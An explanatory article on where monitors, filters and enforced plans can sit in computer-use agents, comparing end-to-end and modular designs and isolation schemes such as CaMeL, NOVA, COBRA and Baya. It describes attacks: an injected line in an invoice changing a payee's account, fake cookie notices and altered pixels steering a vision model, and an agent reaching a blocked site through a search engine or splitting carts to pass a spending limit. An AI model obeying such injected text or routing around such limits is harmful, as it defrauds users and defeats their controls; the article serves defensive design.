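# Where safety checks can live in end-to-end and modular computer-use agents

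## How computer-use agents are built and where a check can go

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by reading a computer screen and issuing clicks, keystrokes or commands. A user types a request in ordinary language, such as ordering groceries or booking a ticket, and the agent works through the same windows, menus and forms that a person would. OpenAI released an early example, Operator, in January 2025. The *Operator System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a model that interprets screenshots and operates the buttons, menus and text fields on the screen. Because such an agent needs no special connection to the software, it can in principle use anything that has a screen. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that an error that would only produce text in a chatbot can cause an agent to delete a file, leak a secret or make an unintended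 transfer.

Developers therefore surround agents with checks. A check is anything that can flag or stop what the agent does, such as a monitor, a filter, a fixed rule or a request for human approval. Where it can go depends partly on how the agent is built, and there are two main designs. In an end-to-end agent, one trained model takes a screenshot and an instruction and outputs the next action. A modular agent has separate parts, typically a planner that decides the steps, an executor that carries them out, and a component that locates things on the screen. Modular agents have a reputation for being easier to oversee. *OmegaUse* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), for instance, says explicit modules make agents easier to control and interpret. The connections between modules give developers more places to put a check, but how useful a check is at a given connection depends on what passes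 through it.

### The loop

Every computer-use agent runs the same cycle of observation, decision and action. The scaffold, which is the ordinary software around the model, takes a screenshot or reads a structured description of the screen. The model receives this observation along with the user's request and some record of earlier steps, and returns an action. The scaffold performs the action with the mouse, the keyboard or a command line, then waits for the screen to update. The cycle repeats until the model marks the task as finished or returns control to the user.

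The useful place for a safety check is between the model returning an action and other software performing it. This gap exists even when a developer trains perception and decision into one network, because separate software still moves the mouse. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a phone agent in which the component that operates the device accepts actions in one format from a model, a human annotator or a maintenance tool. It would also accept them from a safety check that screens the model's actions first.

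Chen and colleagues describe the agent as a policy, π(aₜ | hₜ, oₜ, g, c), which assigns probabilities to actions. Here g is the user's goal, c is a set of constraints, oₜ is the current observation, hₜ is the agent's internal state and aₜ is the next action. The observation is only partial. Windows change independently of the agent, a permission prompt can appear after the agent has formed its plan, and a tool's state may become visible only after the agent has used it. The constraints are also an input to the model, which can misinterpret them or fail to follow them. Software outside the model must therefore enforce any limit that has to hold regardless of what the model does.

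### One function or a chain

ByteDance's UI-TARS is a well-documented end-to-end agent. Qin, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *UI-TARS*, write each of its steps as a single prediction:

P(tₙ, aₙ | instruction, t₁, a₁, …, tₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁, the last N screenshots, oₙ)

The model receives the request, all its earlier thoughts and actions, the last few screenshots and the current one (oₙ). Older screenshots are dropped to save memory. The model then produces a thought tₙ, a short piece of reasoning text, and an action aₙ. Actions come from a fixed vocabulary: Click(x, y), Type(content), Scroll, Drag, Wait, Finished() and a few more. One of them, CallUser(), requests human help with things like logins. The model alone decides when to use it, even though it resembles an approval step. Grounding, which means turning a description such as "the Submit button" into a position on the screen, happens inside the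 network, so the model outputs a click as a pair of coordinates.

Agent S2, from the company Simular, splits the same work among several models. As Agashe, Wong and colleagues (2025) describe in *Agent S2*, a Manager turns the instruction into a list of subgoals g₁, g₂, …, gₙ. A Worker takes the subgoal at the top of the list and picks actions for it one at a time, each with a description in words of its target. The Worker then passes the action to one of three grounding experts. A visual expert takes the screenshot and the description and returns coordinates. A textual expert uses character recognition to find the stretch of text between two given phrases. A structural expert writes values straight into spreadsheet cells by program. The whole chain runs:

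instruction → list of subgoals → action and description of its target → coordinates → click

*Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) expresses the difference in two formulas. A pipeline agent acts by a = f(π_θ), where π_θ is what the language model would do and f is hand-written logic that constrains and reshapes it. For a model-native agent (the paper's term for end-to-end), the formula is π_agent ≡ π_θ, meaning the agent's policy is the model's policy. Taken literally, the second formula would allow checks only before or after the model. That is roughly right for how the agent decides but overstated for how it acts, because a scaffold still executes whatever the model returns, and a developer can add logic there without retraining the model.

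### From pipelines to trained models, and the hybrids between

Qin and colleagues describe the history in stages, beginning with office-automation software that followed fixed rules and usually needed direct access to the programs it controlled. Next came frameworks, which wrapped a general model such as GPT-4o in hand-written prompts, memory stores and tools. Qin and colleagues object that developers have to rewrite a framework's workflow whenever an interface changes, and that a fault in one module can disrupt all the others. They instead trained a single network to handle all of the agent's behaviour, which developers call a native agent. ByteDance followed with the agent in its *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), which keeps the single policy and adds terminal commands and calls to external tools. Baidu's OmegaUse and Xiaomi-GUI-0 came in 2026. These labels are imprecise. Zhang and colleagues,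 for example, present OmegaUse as end-to-end training, but they train one model for grounding and a separate one for navigation.

Developers kept building frameworks, and at least one framework became less modular. In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025) built Agent S3 by removing the Manager, a separate planner, from Agent S2. They argue that newer models could hold a short plan in context, and that a separate planner sometimes hurt performance because its subgoals became outdated. Removing it raised the success rate by nine points on their desktop benchmark and halved the time per task. This is awkward for anyone hoping to check plans, because the agent improved after losing the component that wrote the plan down.

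Hybrid agents combine clicking with code. In the modular *CoAct-1* (2025), an orchestrator hands each subtask either to a Programmer, which writes Python or Bash scripts, or to an operator that works the screen. Other hybrids train one model to do both. *UltraCUA* (2025) describes a model that mixes basic screen actions with programmatic tools. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Helix*, define a single action space that combines screen actions, control actions such as ending the task, and code that runs directly in the operating system. When they simply gave a code tool to a model that worked by clicking, its success rate fell from about 34% to about 32%, so they trained the model to choose between clicking and coding. No outside component makes that choice or can review it before it appears as an action. *Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a general-purpose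 agent three channels (code, accessibility data and the screen), adds no planner of its own, and lets the model choose among them.

Chen and colleagues observe that a click carries little meaning in itself but can still confirm something destructive, whereas a shell command is usually easier to audit and reaches further, into files, networks and processes. *HybridCUA* (2026) partly loses this auditing advantage because its agent does everything through a single bash action, including clicks, which it writes as small Python programs inside the command. A rule that looks only at which tool the agent is using can't tell these actions apart, so it has to parse the command.

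### Three sources of harm

OpenAI sorted the dangers of Operator by whether the user, the model or the website might be at fault. Anthropic divides the dangers of its own agents in much the same way, and the academic benchmark *OS-Harm* bases its tasks on this division.

Misuse comes from the user. Anthropic counts carelessness as misuse as well as malice, for example when a user tells the agent to run a destructive command without understanding it. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026), a study of phone agents, points out that misuse is distinct because there is no outside instruction for the agent to resist, and the only question is whether it should refuse its own user.

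An agent can make mistakes even when no one has bad intent. Before adding safeguards, OpenAI ran Operator's model on 100 typical requests and found 13 mistakes. Eight were easy to undo. The other five included an email sent to the wrong recipient, a medication reminder set for the wrong date, and two cases where the agent removed email labels in bulk.

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a page, file or image that the agent reads, and the agent may obey them. This is possible because the user's request and the attacker's text reach the model through the same kind of input, and only training teaches the model to treat them differently. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) lists files, tools and network-accessible content as the routes for these attacks. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer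 Use*, cite a crawl of 1.2 billion web addresses that found 15,300 injections.

The same click may carry out a user's fraud, a model's mistake or an attacker's instruction. A check that sees only the click may be unable to tell which, so it needs other information. Much of what follows is about where it can get that information.

### Seven places for a check

1. The user's instruction. Both designs have it, in the same form. A check here can refuse a request, or send it back for clarification, before the agent opens a single window. It is the natural place to catch open misuse. It can do nothing about a malicious page that the agent has yet to visit.

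2. The observation, before the model reads it. This too exists in both designs. OpenAI runs a monitor that looks at Operator's screen and pauses the agent when it suspects an injection. Seip and colleagues go further and mask the whole screenshot by default, then uncover only those regions that nobody but the site's operator can alter. Their rules work on the accessibility tree, a structured description of the screen that software can read without looking at pixels. The designs differ in who does the reading. A modular agent can give the masked image to its planner and let a second model, which has no power to act, read the rest. In an end-to-end agent the reader is also the actor, so anything a filter misses goes straight to the part that clicks.

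3. The plan. Only modular agents have it as a separate object, and only those that keep a planner; Agent S3 no longer does. Where it exists, a person or a program can read the list of steps before the first click. An end-to-end agent may write a plan into its thoughts, but no other component depends on that text.

4. The reasoning text or internal activity. Both designs have this, though access varies. UI-TARS writes a thought before each action. Some caution about such text is in order, because of where it comes from. In the first of two annotation stages, Qin and colleagues showed a model the action a person had already taken and had it compose a thought to match. ByteDance's later team tried adding reasoning to recorded actions after the fact, found in a pilot that it did not work, and had annotators speak their thoughts aloud as they went, according to the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report*.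 A model that has learned from explanations fitted to known actions may well produce more of the same. Internal activity, meaning the numbers a network computes on the way to its output, is open to whoever runs the model. A framework that rents a commercial model over the internet normally gets only the text.

5. The proposed action. Both designs have it, in different languages. An end-to-end agent offers Click(x, y), and an action checker, a check that judges a proposed action before it runs, must consult the screen to find out what lies at that position. Seip and colleagues stress that a click is harmless in form and takes its effect from whatever is under the cursor, which makes rules for clicks hard to write. In Agent S2 a description such as "the Pay button" comes first, and a checker can read it. But the description records what the Worker wanted. The grounding expert may put the pointer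 somewhere else, so a checker that has approved the words has not yet approved the click.

6. The resulting browser, system or network call. A click on a payment button becomes a request to a bank's server, and a script becomes a process that opens files. This point is nearly identical in both designs because it lies outside the agent altogether. InfoQ reports that Anthropic relies on limits of this type, fixed in software, on an agent's files, network and execution environment. Coverage is the difficulty. A rule inside the browser never meets a script that runs in the operating system, and a network filter outside the browser can often read where an encrypted request is going but not what it contains.

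7. The record afterwards. Both designs can have it, and a modular agent can add its subgoals and target descriptions. Xiaomi's system archives the task, the state of the application and account, the screenshots, the actions, their execution status, timestamps and any exceptions. Agent S3's developers produce something more readable. A model compares the screen before each action with the screen three seconds later, with a marker on the pointer's position and a close-up of the area around it, and writes down what changed. They built these narratives to choose the best of several attempts, but an auditor could use them too.

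The screen can change after an action is judged but before it is performed. Wang and colleagues address this with guards that run immediately before each input. When the agent addresses a control by its accessibility reference, the guard looks the control up again and blocks the input if the control has vanished or been replaced. When the agent gives coordinates, the guard compares the current window layout with the one in the last screenshot. They intended these guards for reliability rather than defence. Because the coordinate guard compares windows, it would probably miss a web page that swapped one button for another inside an unchanged window.

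### An invoice in the browser

Suppose a bookkeeper asks an agent to pay the March invoice from Larkfield Printing. The agent opens the email, reads the attached invoice for €1,240, goes to the bank's website, fills in the payee, account number and amount, and presses Pay. Suppose also that an attacker has added a line to the invoice saying that the supplier's bank details have changed.

| Where the check sits | End-to-end agent | Modular agent with a planner |
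|---|---|---|
| Instruction | An ordinary request, with no account number in it | The same |
| Observation | A screenshot of the invoice, false line included, on its way to the model that will act | The same screenshot, which the scaffold can keep from the planner |
| Plan | None, or a sentence among the thoughts | "Open invoice; open bank site; enter payee, account and amount; confirm" |
| Reasoning or internal activity | Perhaps "the bank details have changed, I will use the new ones" | Similar text from the executor, plus messages between the parts |
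| Proposed action | Type(account number), then Click(812, 640) | The same, with the descriptions "account field" and "Pay button" |
| Resulting call | A payment order with payee, account and amount | The same |
| Record | Screenshots, thoughts and actions | The same, plus subgoals and descriptions |

The plan in the right-hand column is the same whether or not the attack works, because the attacker changed a value and left the steps alone. A reviewer who approved the plan would have approved the fraud. Seip and colleagues make the general point that keeping an agent's planner away from untrusted text protects the order of the steps but not the data that flow through them. They propose comparing each such value with an expectation drawn from a trusted source by a component that never sees that value. For the invoice, this would mean looking up Larkfield's account number in the company's own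 supplier records and comparing it with the number the agent is about to use.

A comparison like that can be made at the proposed action or at the payment order, and end-to-end and modular agents have both points. It would also catch some honest errors. OpenAI found that Operator tended to read long strings off the screen instead of copying them, and got characters wrong in strings such as wallet addresses. Bank account numbers are the same sort of string. The comparison would do little to stop misuse, since a bookkeeper who had added a friend's company to the supplier records would pass every row of the table.

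A hybrid agent might write a script that produces a payment file for the bank's bulk-upload page instead of filling in the form. A checker in the browser would then detect the file upload and the click on Confirm, but not the account number inside the file. To check that number, developers need to add a check where the script runs or build the browser checker to open the file.

### Three tests for an auditable intervention

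To count as an auditable intervention, a check should receive a meaningful description of the action, such as "pay €1,240 to this account" rather than "click at 812, 640". It should also be able to stop the action before it takes effect, and it should leave a record that an outsider can verify.

What an action means tends to be easiest to determine early, when the agent describes it in words, or late, when it becomes a structured call. It is hardest to determine in between, where an end-to-end agent outputs coordinates. A checker can recover the meaning there by looking up what is under the pointer, but the result depends on the quality of the source, and accessibility data are incomplete. Wang and colleagues note that custom-drawn content may have no accessible elements and that some items are missing until the application draws them.

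Whether a check can stop an action depends on when the check runs and how much the action does. A monitor that reads logs overnight is too late to stop the actions it reviews. A script bundles many steps into one action, so a checker can judge them only once, as a whole, before the script runs. Smaller actions sent as a batch can still be checked one at a time. The guards in Hybrid Computer Use test each action just before it runs, and a failed test cancels that action and the rest of the batch. Human approval can also stop an action if the user reads the prompt. Seip and colleagues worry about confirmation fatigue, where users who face repeated prompts start approving them unread.

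Verification is the test that developers have written least about. Screenshots and timestamps from the scaffold are better evidence than the agent's thoughts, which are its own account of itself. A bank's log of the payment order is better still, because neither the agent nor the company running it can rewrite that log. Agent S3's narratives are easy to read but come from another model, so an auditor would want the underlying images. The record also has to separate what the agent sent from what happened. Accessibility software on Linux reports that it invoked an operation, but this doesn't establish that the intended change followed, so Hybrid Computer Use marks some effects as unknown. An auditor also needs to know what the check was shown, what it decided, and which version of the rule it applied. Xiaomi's archive has no field for this, which is reasonable because it exists to support training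 and evaluation.

### Plans that bind and plans that describe

A plan is binding when software runs only the steps in the approved plan, in the order and under the conditions it sets. Security researchers call this guarantee control-flow integrity. A descriptive plan only states what the agent expects to do. If the agent tries a step outside it, the step still runs, and at best someone notices.

In Agent S2, a separate module called the Manager writes the plan in its own format, but the plan only describes the expected steps and doesn't restrict what the agent does. After every subgoal, the Manager takes the latest screenshot and rewrites the remaining subgoals, so a person who approved the list at the start has in effect approved only the first item. Within a subgoal, the Worker can choose any clicks. Because the Manager reads the screen before each rewrite, text that an attacker has placed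 on a page can enter the next version of the plan. Agashe and colleagues had good reasons for this design. The opening screen often shows only part of what the task needs, and pop-ups and background applications interfere along the way. An agent that cannot revise its plan copes badly with both.

A plan can securely constrain an agent only if it is fixed before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written, which is the idea behind isolated planning. The planner then has to anticipate content it isn't allowed to see. *Beyond Pipelines* gives the formula a = f(π_θ), in which f is the hand-written part. To enforce the plan, f would need to be able to reject what the model proposes, but in many frameworks it only passes the proposal along. Even with a fully enforced plan, if an approved step is "enter the account number from the invoice" and the invoice contains an attacker's account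 number, the software will enter that number.

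## What a fixed plan can guarantee when the planner never sees the screen

Under isolated planning, the planner fixes the steps without reading the invoice. A model still has to read it, though, and may obey an attacker's text. Several research groups deal with this by using two models. The first writes the plan and never receives outside content, while the second reads that content but cannot change the plan.

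### Two models, one without tools

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed this split for assistants that read email and call tools. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call the tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes data between them and stores values under names. To summarise the latest email, the privileged model sends the controller three instructions: fetch the email and store it as VAR1, have the quarantined model summarise VAR1 and store the result as VAR2, and display VAR2. The privileged model handles only the names, except that Willison allows an answer to go back to it if software can confirm that the answer belongs to a fixed set of categories. Willison calls the solution "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and a single mistake that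 lets untrusted text through to the privileged model undoes the protection.

The proposal also had a gap, which Google DeepMind's researchers pointed out when they published their own system, CaMeL. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes their example. A user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans every step correctly, but the quarantined model has to read the address from the notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can make it return a different address, so the document goes to the attacker.

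CaMeL's planner writes the whole task as a program in a restricted form of Python, and a custom interpreter runs it. The interpreter tracks where each value came from, so it can trace the address back to the notes. A policy can then allow the email only if the recipient is trusted, and otherwise prompt the user. Somebody has to write and maintain these policies, which DeepMind's researchers concede is a burden.

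*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's Fides, which keeps the two models but has its planner choose one tool call at a time instead of writing a complete plan first. When a tool returns untrusted data, Fides puts the data in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. Fides labels each piece of data, and anything computed from untrusted data is also labeled untrusted. Before a consequential call, software checks the labels against a policy, which can allow a web search to influence the text of a message but not its recipient.

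Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections against text-based assistants. Fides stopped every attack when it had suitable policies, but when the researchers switched off the policy checks, practical attacks worked against every planner they tried, including Fides. So even for text, hiding content from the planner was only part of the protection.

### Why the steps are safe and the values are not

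Control-flow integrity, the guarantee that only the steps in the approved plan can run, follows from what the planner receives. Let T be the user's request, F the list of functions a plan may call, and E everything in the environment, including whatever an attacker has put there. The planner P produces the plan

Π = P(T, F)

and the interpreter then runs Π against E. Because E is not an input to P, the plan is the same whatever E contains. The interpreter makes only the calls written in Π, in the order and under the conditions that Π sets. So nothing in E can add a call. If a page tells the agent to forward the user's emails and Π contains no call that forwards emails, the attack fails.

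This argument doesn't depend on how persuasive the text is or how easily the quarantined model follows it, which is its advantage over filters and trained resistance. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) cites work in which attackers who adapted to their target got past twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections.

E still affects what the agent does, because the plan's variables take their values from E and the plan's branches depend on those values. Preventing this requires a separate property called data-flow integrity. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) defines it as meaning that untrusted data cannot influence which authorised branch runs or set an action's critical parameters. An agent that follows its plan but pays the account number on a doctored invoice has control-flow integrity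 but not data-flow integrity.

The guarantee also depends on the interpreter having no exploitable bugs and the user's request being trustworthy. The request isn't trustworthy if someone tricks the user into pasting in an attacker's text. Even when both conditions hold, the interpreter will carry out any mistakes in the planner's plan.

Some tasks cannot have a plan of this kind. Costa and colleagues call a task t data independent if

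⋂ ⟦t⟧(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d in D

where D is the set of possible contents of the user's data and ⟦t⟧(d) is the set of action sequences that solve the task when the data are d. In words, at least one sequence must work whatever the data turn out to be. "Send my three latest emails to a colleague" qualifies, since the planner can refer to the emails by name. "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" does not, because the planner would have to read the list to know what to do.

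### Planning for an unseen screen

By that definition, much ordinary work on a screen is data dependent. For example, a cookie notice may cover the page, or the browser may not be open. A click also has no fixed meaning, unlike a text-based assistant's tool for sending an email to a given recipient. Most computer-use agents handle this by looking at the screen after every action, but isolation prevents the planner from doing so.

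Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted CaMeL to screens. They reasoned that although screens vary endlessly, the situations an agent might meet at any one step are predictable enough to list. Their planner therefore writes a program with a branch for each situation. They call the planning method NOVA (Navigating via Observation, Verification, and Action), after the three things a plan does at each step:

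- Observe: the plan has a quarantined vision model describe the screen, or it reads text from the page's structured description.
- Verify: a function called verify_hypothesis has a quarantined language model compare that description with an expected condition. It returns OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN, and the interpreter uses the answer to choose a branch.
- Act: the plan clicks or types, usually at coordinates that the vision model has found from a description in words.

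The planner writes these calls in advance and never learns what they return. For the Larkfield invoice, a heavily shortened plan might look like this (the example is invented):

```
account = read("account number on the open invoice")
amount  = read("total on the open invoice")
open_site("the bank's address")
screen = describe("which page is showing, and what covers it?")

if verify(screen, "a cookie notice covers the page"):
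    click(find("button that accepts the notice"))

if verify(screen, "the bank's home page is showing"):
    click(find("link to make a new payment"))
elif not verify(screen, "the payment form is showing"):
    stop("unexpected page")

type_into(find("account number field"), account)
type_into(find("amount field"), amount)
click(find("Pay button"))
```

Every call to read, describe, verify or find goes to a quarantined model. Real plans are much longer, as the averages from Foerster and colleagues show. The middle column covers their first attempt, when the planner had only general instructions.

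| Average per plan | Text tasks (AgentDojo) | Screen tasks, general instructions | Screen tasks, NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 52 | 72 | 213 |
| Function calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |
| Branches that depend on a model's reading of the environment | 1.9 | 7.9 | 24.2 |

In any given run, about half the calls in a NOVA plan are fallbacks that go unused. They make a large difference to the results. On 60 tasks with three attempts each, the agent solved 11 with general instructions and 35 with NOVA. But the last row of the table is also a count of the places where a false reading could change the agent's course, so the branches that make a blind plan robust also give an attacker more targets.

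Much of the improvement came from advice in the planner's instructions, such as how to dismiss cookie notices and what to try if a click has no effect. Navigating unfamiliar sites remained hard. One task, worded only as "Browse the natural products database", starts on drugs.com, where the right link is several pages down. Without strong prompting, the planner tended to leave the site and search the web for a different database mentioned in its training data.

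### How many tasks the isolated agent completes

Foerster and colleagues used OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks. Scripts score all but 30 of the tasks, which can't be scored this way and count as successes by default. In the paper's two headline results, isolation retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance and improves a small open model's by up to 19%. Both results compare several attempts with one.

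The 57% figure is for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Without isolation and with a limit of 15 steps, it solved 109 of the 339 scorable tasks. The researchers then ran the isolated version on only those 109 tasks, and it solved 62 (57%) in at least one of five attempts and 31 (28.4%) in a single attempt. The single-attempt figure slightly overstates the loss from isolation, because even without isolation Claude would probably not solve all 109 again. The five-attempt figure overstates practical performance, because it assumes that something can pick out the successful attempt, and on a real computer a failed attempt may already have sent an email or changed a file. The baseline was also low, at 37.7% overall (including default successes) with 15 steps, compared with a published 58.1% with 50.

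The 19% gain is for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small ByteDance model whose score rose from 24.4% to 29.0%. The isolated agent had three attempts per task, while the unprotected baseline had one. The baseline score counts 60 solved tasks plus the 30 default successes. With one attempt each and the default successes removed, the isolated agent solved 51 of 339 tasks (15.0%) and the unprotected agent solved 60 (17.7%), so isolation reduced the number of tasks solved by 15%.

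Even that comparison favors the isolated agent, because its plans came from GPT-5, a much stronger model, while the baseline was the small model working alone. The planner matters a great deal. When Foerster and colleagues kept the planner and swapped the vision model, results on 60 tasks stayed between 65% and 68% over five attempts.

Zingrillo and colleagues provide a cleaner estimate. They built a later isolated agent, COBRA, and gave the same model both roles. Over five attempts at 361 desktop tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 184 as an ordinary agent and 140 under isolation. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, solved 152 and 92, respectively. Under isolation, Sonnet therefore solved about 76% as many tasks as it did as an ordinary agent, and Kimi about 61%.

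Other groups have had much worse results with the original design. Seip and colleagues ran it on 36 OSWorld tasks, where it completed 8.3%, against 58.3% for an unprotected agent. In *Secure-CUA*, Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026) ran it on 400 website tasks with three frontier models, where it completed an average of 13.17%, against 55.12%. Both groups were comparing it with their own designs and may have tuned it less carefully than its inventors did. But if it works well only after heavy tuning by its inventors, developers can't rely on it yet.

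Token use depends on how often the planner runs. On 17 tasks, the CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent. A version based on Fides used 29.6 times as many, because it resends the whole history to the planner at every step. With up to five attempts at each task, the model charges for all 17 were $5.40 for the CaMeL version and $76.07 for the Fides version.

The Fides version also gives up some isolation. A planner that works one step at a time can't branch on a value it isn't allowed to see, so Foerster and colleagues let it read yes-or-no answers about the value. To limit the information this reveals, they capped the number of calls and the number of times the planner could query the same variable. The Fides version solved 20 of 60 tasks in one attempt, while the CaMeL version solved 25.

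### False perception

Foerster and colleagues also attacked their own design. In an attack they call branch steering, the attacker changes what the quarantined model perceives, so that the agent takes a path the planner wrote for a different situation. The attacker doesn't need to add an instruction. In their main example, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice. Nearly every browsing plan includes a step for dismissing these notices, so the agent may click the advertisement and end up on the attacker's site. In another attack, they altered the pixels of an advertisement so that the vision model chose the wrong link on the page and gave a plausible reason for its choice.

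Two further defences use redundancy. In the first, another model compares the proposed click with the page's structured description. The second adds a model from a different vendor, which compares the vision model's answer with the screenshot. Against a more advanced form of the attack, the first defence caught 6 of 10 imitation notices and the second caught 5 of 10. The first also raised false alarms on 4 of 17 harmless tasks, and the second on 3. Neither stopped the pixel attack. These are small samples, but an attacker can keep trying, so catching about half the attempts is little protection. Both defences rely on models that read content the attacker controls, so the argument for control-flow integrity doesn't cover them.

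An attacker can also mislead the vision model without changing which branch of the plan the agent follows. Choudhary and colleagues asked an agent with the same design to upvote a particular forum post. They placed content on the page that made the vision model return the position of the downvote button on a different post. In four of five runs, the agent clicked that button while executing the plan exactly as written.

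Zingrillo and colleagues measured how much a fixed plan helps against attacks of this type, using a benchmark they wrote of 101 tasks ranging from bank transfers to changes in clinical doses. They ran the attacks that suited general agents against two such agents. The attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against an ordinary agent and 89.5% against a plain dual-model agent. Because they designed the attacks around this weakness, the rates are weak evidence of how often such attacks would work in practice. But the small difference between them suggests that a fixed plan provides almost no defence against an attacker who doesn't try to change the plan.

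### What the guarantee still buys

Foerster and colleagues reply that an attacker is confined to actions in the plan, and that this makes the serious attacks harder. An attacker can redirect the agent to another website with one deception, at a step found in most browsing plans. Stealing data requires a plan that reads something and later sends something, plus a deception at each of those steps. Diverting money requires that the user has asked for a payment, that the agent is logged in, and that at least two deceptions fit together, such as one for the recipient field and one for the confirm button.

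The estimate for payments seems too optimistic in the invoice example. The attacker needs to supply only one false value, the account number, because the agent will find the real field and the real Pay button by itself.

Their other main point is that someone can review the plan before it runs. Unlike Agent S2's subgoals, this plan binds the agent, so an approval covers everything that follows. But the plan is long, and few bookkeepers would read 213 lines of code with 40 branches to pay one invoice. A reviewer also can't reuse an approval when the planner writes a new plan. When Foerster and colleagues generated three plans for the same task, the plans shared almost no complete execution paths (average overlap was 0.044, where 1 means identical sets).

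Software could do much of the work of reviewing a plan. Because a plan marks each point where an outside value enters, a simple program could find the line that takes the account number from the invoice and prompt the bookkeeper to check only that line. It could also list every website the plan names. It couldn't establish what each click will do, because the plan only describes the click's target. Foerster and colleagues leave the translation of coordinates into meaningful actions to future work.

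Isolation also helps protect privacy. A company can rent a powerful model to write the plans and run a small model on its own machines to read the screen, so the rented model never receives a screenshot.

### Later designs

Zingrillo and colleagues' COBRA keeps the complete plan and adds limits on the values. Its planner attaches constraints to each branch, such as which sites it may contact and what a field may contain, and software outside the models enforces them on network requests and tool calls. If the plan needs a critical value that no trusted source can supply, COBRA prompts the user for it during planning. For the invoice, it would prompt the bookkeeper for Larkfield's account number before reading the one on the page. COBRA blocked every attack in its developers' benchmark and wrongly blocked 4 of 138 harmless runs. However, it can't check values that are missing from a request,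 so it has no reliable way to enforce a price limit if a shop's checkout request lists item numbers but no total.

*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents Baya, whose planner never sees the screen. Instead, the planner writes a program that calls operations the researchers wrote and documented by hand for each website. Baya completed more tasks than an unprotected agent, and no attack succeeded on a benchmark of web injections. The good documentation helps explain why the planner did so well without seeing the screen, but somebody has to build such an interface for every site. Chow and colleagues leave manipulated values out of scope, so a seller's text could still lead Baya to buy a counterfeit.

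Other groups let the planner see part of the screen and decide one step at a time. In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) replace reviews, comments and similar regions with labelled placeholders. The planner can ask a quarantined model about a region, but the answer must be a yes or no, a number, a date or an item from a list. This raised the cost per task by a factor of 1.05 to 1.84. The method relies on an honest site owner and on correct labels, which are hard to produce automatically. When Seip and colleagues had models write the labels, the method left 37% to 44% of untrusted free-text elements visible. Their own system, SA-CUA, hides everything by default and left none of those elements visible, but it also hid more than half of the trusted elements.

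Choudhary and colleagues have the planner write a small program before each action. The program fixes what the agent will ask about the hidden regions and how it may use the answers. A separate model then looks for the click target on the masked screen, which removes the vulnerability that their upvoting attack had exploited.

| Design | What the planner sees | When it fixes the steps | Tasks completed, against an unprotected agent |
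|---|---|---|---|
| NOVA (Foerster and colleagues) | Nothing on the screen | Whole task, before the run | 15.0% against 17.7% (339 desktop tasks, one attempt, stronger planner) |
| COBRA (Zingrillo and colleagues) | Approved descriptions of sites and tools | Whole task, before the run | 38.8% against 51.0% (361 desktop tasks, five attempts, Claude Sonnet 5) |
| Baya (Chow and colleagues) | Documentation of each site's operations | Whole task, with repairs after a failure | 77.8% against 66.7% (581 website tasks) |
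| Content masking (Nikolić and colleagues) | The page without its untrusted regions | One step at a time | About equal (100 tasks on ten purpose-built sites) |
| SA-CUA (Seip and colleagues) | Only regions that rules mark as trusted | One step at a time | 31% to 39% against 58% (36 desktop tasks) |
| Secure-CUA (Choudhary and colleagues) | The page without its untrusted regions | One action at a time | 53.55% against 55.12% (400 website tasks) |

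The benchmarks differ too much to rank the designs. Secure-CUA's result also depends on masking rules that the researchers wrote by hand, and they measured it only on harmless pages, relying on a proof for its security. Still, among the designs that work through an ordinary screen or web page, the two that come closest to an unprotected agent's performance let the planner see part of the page and don't have it write a complete plan. These designs can keep an attacker's text away from the planner, but a reviewer can check only the user's request at the start. The bookkeeper could approve each action as it came up, but that risks confirmation fatigue.

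## Prototypes that enforce rules in the browser or operating system

Isolating the planner does not determine what a click will do. If an assistant sends email by calling send_email(to, subject, body), software can enforce a rule such as "write only to colleagues" by checking the first argument. If the agent outputs click(612, 344) instead, the software can't apply the rule, because the coordinates don't show whether that point holds a Send button, an advertisement or blank space. People write the policy at one level and software has to enforce it at another, a mismatch that security researchers call the semantic gap.

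*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that ordinary computers enforce rules in layers. The operating system controls which files a browser may write, and the browser controls which cookies go to which website. But agents turn a plain-language request directly into low-level actions, with no layer in between that would be a natural place for a rule.

Writing rules about clicks works badly because there are too many routes to the same page for anyone to list and block them all. In *ceLLMate*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) tried to keep an agent away from Hacker News by blocking direct navigation to the site, but the agent searched for it on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

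### One payment rule, three forms of action

Take the rule "no payment above 100 dollars without approval" and a payment of $140.

If the agent has a payment tool, it might call pay(payee="Larkfield Printing", amount=140, currency="USD"). The check is a single comparison, and a log of the call records exactly what the check compared. Two payments of $70 would still pass, however. Meng and colleagues discuss the same loophole for a shopping limit of $50, which an agent could evade with two carts of $49. Their system can count matching requests, so a policy can allow only one checkout.

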